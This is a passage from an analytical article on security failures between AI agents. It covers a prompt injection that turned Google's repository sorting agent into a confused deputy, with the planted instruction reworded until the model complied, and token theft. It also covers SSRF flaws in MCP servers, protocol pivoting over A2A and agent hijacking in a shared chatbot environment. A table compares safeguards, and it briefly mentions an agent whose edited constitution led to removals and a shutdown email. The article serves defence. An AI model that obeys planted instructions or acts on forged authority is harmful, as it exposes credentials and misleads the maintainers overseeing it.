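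However, Google had given the sorting agent a user account with collaborator status, so the software trusted its comments. An attacker could use the sorting agent as a confused deputy by hiding an instruction in a pull request that induced it to post the command. The software would then start the privileged agent and pass it the attacker's text.

Here ordinary software accepted the comment under a fixed rule based on the account's identity, so no language model had to be persuaded to trust another agent. The identity check was correct, because the comment did come from the trusted account. The mistake was to treat everything that account posted as a maintainer's decision when anyone could influence what it posted.

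Lisichkin tested the attack on a copy of the set-up. The model at first ignored the planted instruction, because its developers had told it to follow the project's guidelines for contributions. It complied after Lisichkin rewrote the instruction to look like a normal part of following those guidelines. Other researchers had already made the live agent post a harmless marker, so the first step of the attack had worked in the real repository, but the evidence for the second step comes from the copy.

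Pillar exploited the production system's weakness in a replica, although Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system.

The privileged agent had access to a token that could not change the project's code but could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and approve proposed changes. Lisichkin describes how a patient attacker might first make honest contributions to become a familiar name, then submit a harmful change. The attacker could then use the stolen token to fake a record showing that a maintainer had asked for an automated review and the change had passed.

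Google credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository but decided not to pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the change. That requirement limited the damage, but the invented history was designed to mislead the maintainer. A finance manager who approves a payment after reading only the purchasing agent's account of it is in a similar position.

### The same mistake a few days later

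The weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One analysed issues from the public and posted comments through the same trusted account. The other wrote a fix when it received an instruction from a trusted account. An attacker could again use the public agent to start the privileged one.

The possible damage was greater this time because the privileged agent's environment contained the trusted account's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project. A filter let the agent run only two programs, but one of them could launch others, and the filter did not inspect files that the agent wrote. Lisichkin recorded a demonstration in which text in a public issue led to the theft of the token.

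Lisichkin could not determine from public information whether the token would have let an attacker change the main code directly. Google rated the impact as reduced because its staff import and review code internally before it reaches the codebase, but it confirmed that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models. The affected workflows were gone from the repository by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

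A more secure login for the trusted account would not have stopped either attack. Giving the public agents a separate identity would have helped only if the rule for starting the privileged agents had excluded that identity. Lisichkin therefore recommends that companies give agents their own narrow identities instead of attaching them to human accounts.

Limiting agents' authority is a more direct remedy. A maintainer could issue a signed permission for one review of one change, and the privileged agent would start only after receiving it. Even if an attacker persuaded the public agent to write something malicious, that agent would have no such permission to pass on. Lisichkin similarly advises that no agent should be able to start a more privileged one unless the system requires something that a prompt injection cannot forge.

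A reputation score would probably have favoured the attack, because the sorting agent did useful work every day. It would also have favoured the patient attacker, who had a history of honest contributions. The evidence on checking purpose is mixed. The sorting agent's instructions described its job, which stopped Lisichkin's first attempt but not the version written to match that job.

### Five fixes for unchecked addresses

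In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed a type of flaw he had reported in their MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang, Indonesia.

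The flaw is called server-side request forgery. An agent gives the server all or part of a web address, and the server contacts it without checking where it leads. Anyone who can steer the agent can therefore make the server contact systems inside the organisation that outsiders cannot reach directly.

JPMorgan's server, for example, had two tools for fetching documents. One accepted only addresses on an approved list, while the other accepted any address. JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched from addresses supplied by the caller.

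Google's flaw was in software that connects agents to databases. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the flaw scored 8.0 out of 10 for severity and that Google fixed it in version 1.5.0. Google's public advisory confirms the fix and credits Mohiuddin. Mohiuddin's own account is the source for most of the details about the other organisations, and for the claim that five US federal servers still have unresolved findings.

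Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake. The five fixes support this, but it is hard to judge how strongly without the number of servers he examined. Five flawed servers out of ten would suggest a much more common problem than five out of a thousand.

The fixes concern how a tool handles an address, and they do not show that one agent obeyed another. Mohiuddin makes his claim about trust between agents in a June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), which he signed with the surname Syed. In it, he describes how an attacker can move from one agent protocol to another, which he calls protocol pivoting.

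In this pattern, an agent reads content containing an attacker's instruction, then uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service. It delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The five fixes apply to the second of these steps. The draft reports no test of the complete sequence and leaves movement between protocols for further analysis. Its detection results come from servers that Mohiuddin set up with the flaws in place. Antipov writes that a receiving agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than input from outside. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often agents do so.

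### A new class of flaw or an old one

It is debatable whether protocol pivoting is a new class of flaw or ordinary prompt injection followed by extra steps. The draft partly supports the second reading, since the sequence begins with an injected instruction and the later steps would not occur without it. Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy are also old problems. Mohiuddin acknowledges that earlier work described pivoting among components that share an MCP context.

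He argues for treating it separately because defences designed for one protocol at a time do not address movement between protocols. Each check may be correct for its own step. The MCP server receives a call from a genuine client, and the second agent receives a task from another genuine agent, but neither can detect that an attacker's text started the sequence.

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) examines a case in which information returned by a local MCP tool ends up in a message to a remote A2A agent. It cites Mohiuddin's draft but studies data leaks, not obedience to a trusted peer.

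These are old flaws in a newer combination. The label matters mainly because it can affect where a company puts its defences. A company that treats the problem as ordinary prompt injection may concentrate on filtering what the first agent reads. If the filter misses an instruction, later agents may have no defences of their own.

A limit is the right safeguard for the flaw that the five organisations fixed. Mohiuddin recommends that a server check the destination at the moment it connects, because an address that led somewhere harmless during an earlier check can later lead to an internal system. He also recommends separately restricting the server's network access, so that internal systems stay protected if the destination check fails. The equivalent for payments is a bank tool that refuses to pay any account outside the supplier register.

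Requiring proof of identity and a good record would not have helped, because the caller may be a familiar agent that somebody has misled. A language model could check whether a search for public documents needs an internal address, but a fixed rule can block the address more easily and with fewer errors.

Stopping the later steps requires limits on delegation. If the second agent received permission only for its own task, it would not inherit everything the first agent was trusted to do. Antipov adds that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorization for sensitive actions.

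### Agents in a shared environment

A compromised agent can sometimes control others without sending them a request. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) describes flaws that researchers at the security company Varonis found in Google's platform for building chatbots. Customers could add their own code to an agent, and the platform ran it in an environment that all the agents in a project shared. The environment had excessive privileges and let code overwrite important files.

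An attacker with basic permissions could have used one agent's code to take over the others, read their chat logs and steal credentials. Google patched the flaws between April and June 2026.

Checking requests would not have helped here, because no agent trusted another agent's request. An accurate record of each agent's conduct would not have helped either. The remedy was to separate the agents' environments and reduce their privileges. Without that separation, an attacker could also have used stolen credentials to pass identity checks elsewhere.

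### The cases compared

The table shows what each safeguard would probably have done. It leaves out the full protocol-pivoting sequence because the evidence for it is a description, not a documented attack.

| Case | What the receiver relied on | Proof of identity | Good record | Narrow limits | Check of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor in a new Discord channel | Display name and tone | Would have stopped it, if software checked the user ID | Might have helped, if it followed the user ID | Would have reduced the damage | Might have helped, by asking the owner elsewhere |
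| Ash's edited constitution | A linked document that an outsider could change | Would have helped only if the owner had signed the document | No help | Would have stopped the removals | Might have stopped the shutdown email |
| Google's development repository | A comment from a trusted account | Would have helped only with a separate identity that the rule excluded | No help | Would have stopped it | Stopped the first attempt but not the second |
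| MCP servers with unchecked addresses | An address supplied by an agent | No help | No help | Would have stopped it | Might have helped |
| Google's chatbot platform | No request; the agents shared an environment | No help | No help | Would have contained it | No help |

Limits do well in every row, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Security researchers look for access that a system's owner did not intend to give, and the natural fix is to limit that access. A forged invoice that leads to an authorized payment is more likely to go to a company's fraud department than to appear in a list of software flaws. Google's reward programme also does not pay for findings that depend on deceiving a person, so researchers have less reason to look for them. The table may therefore be missing failures that only a check of purpose could catch.

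The cases also do not show how often agents fail. The eleven main case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include a success and failures, and the paper also describes five attacks that did not work as planned. The researchers chose these cases as examples, so the share of failures among them is not a failure rate. They point out that one counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a weakness, whereas measuring a rate would also require counting all the requests that agents handled safely.

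The lack of a documented theft among these cases does not show that such thefts are rare. Lisichkin sent Google a log of attempts by people other than Pillar to inject instructions into the repository's agents. SC Media reports that the attack on the chatbot platform was nearly undetectable through Google's logging, so a victim might have nothing to report. Agent session smuggling, which works through a friendly conversation, likewise comes from a security company's own tests.

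Successful cooperation is even less likely to appear in a security report. *Agents of Chaos* includes one exception, in which researchers asked an agent called Doug to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first suggestions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its request. Mira noticed that the file it had received was suspiciously small and told Doug what had gone wrong. Doug then suggested another address, which worked.

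On another occasion, one of the two agents warned the other that a researcher was manipulating it, and they agreed on a safer policy. Both exchanges depended on an agent being willing to act on what a peer told it. A rule against following any suggestion from another agent would have prevented the paper download and the useful warning along with the harmful requests.
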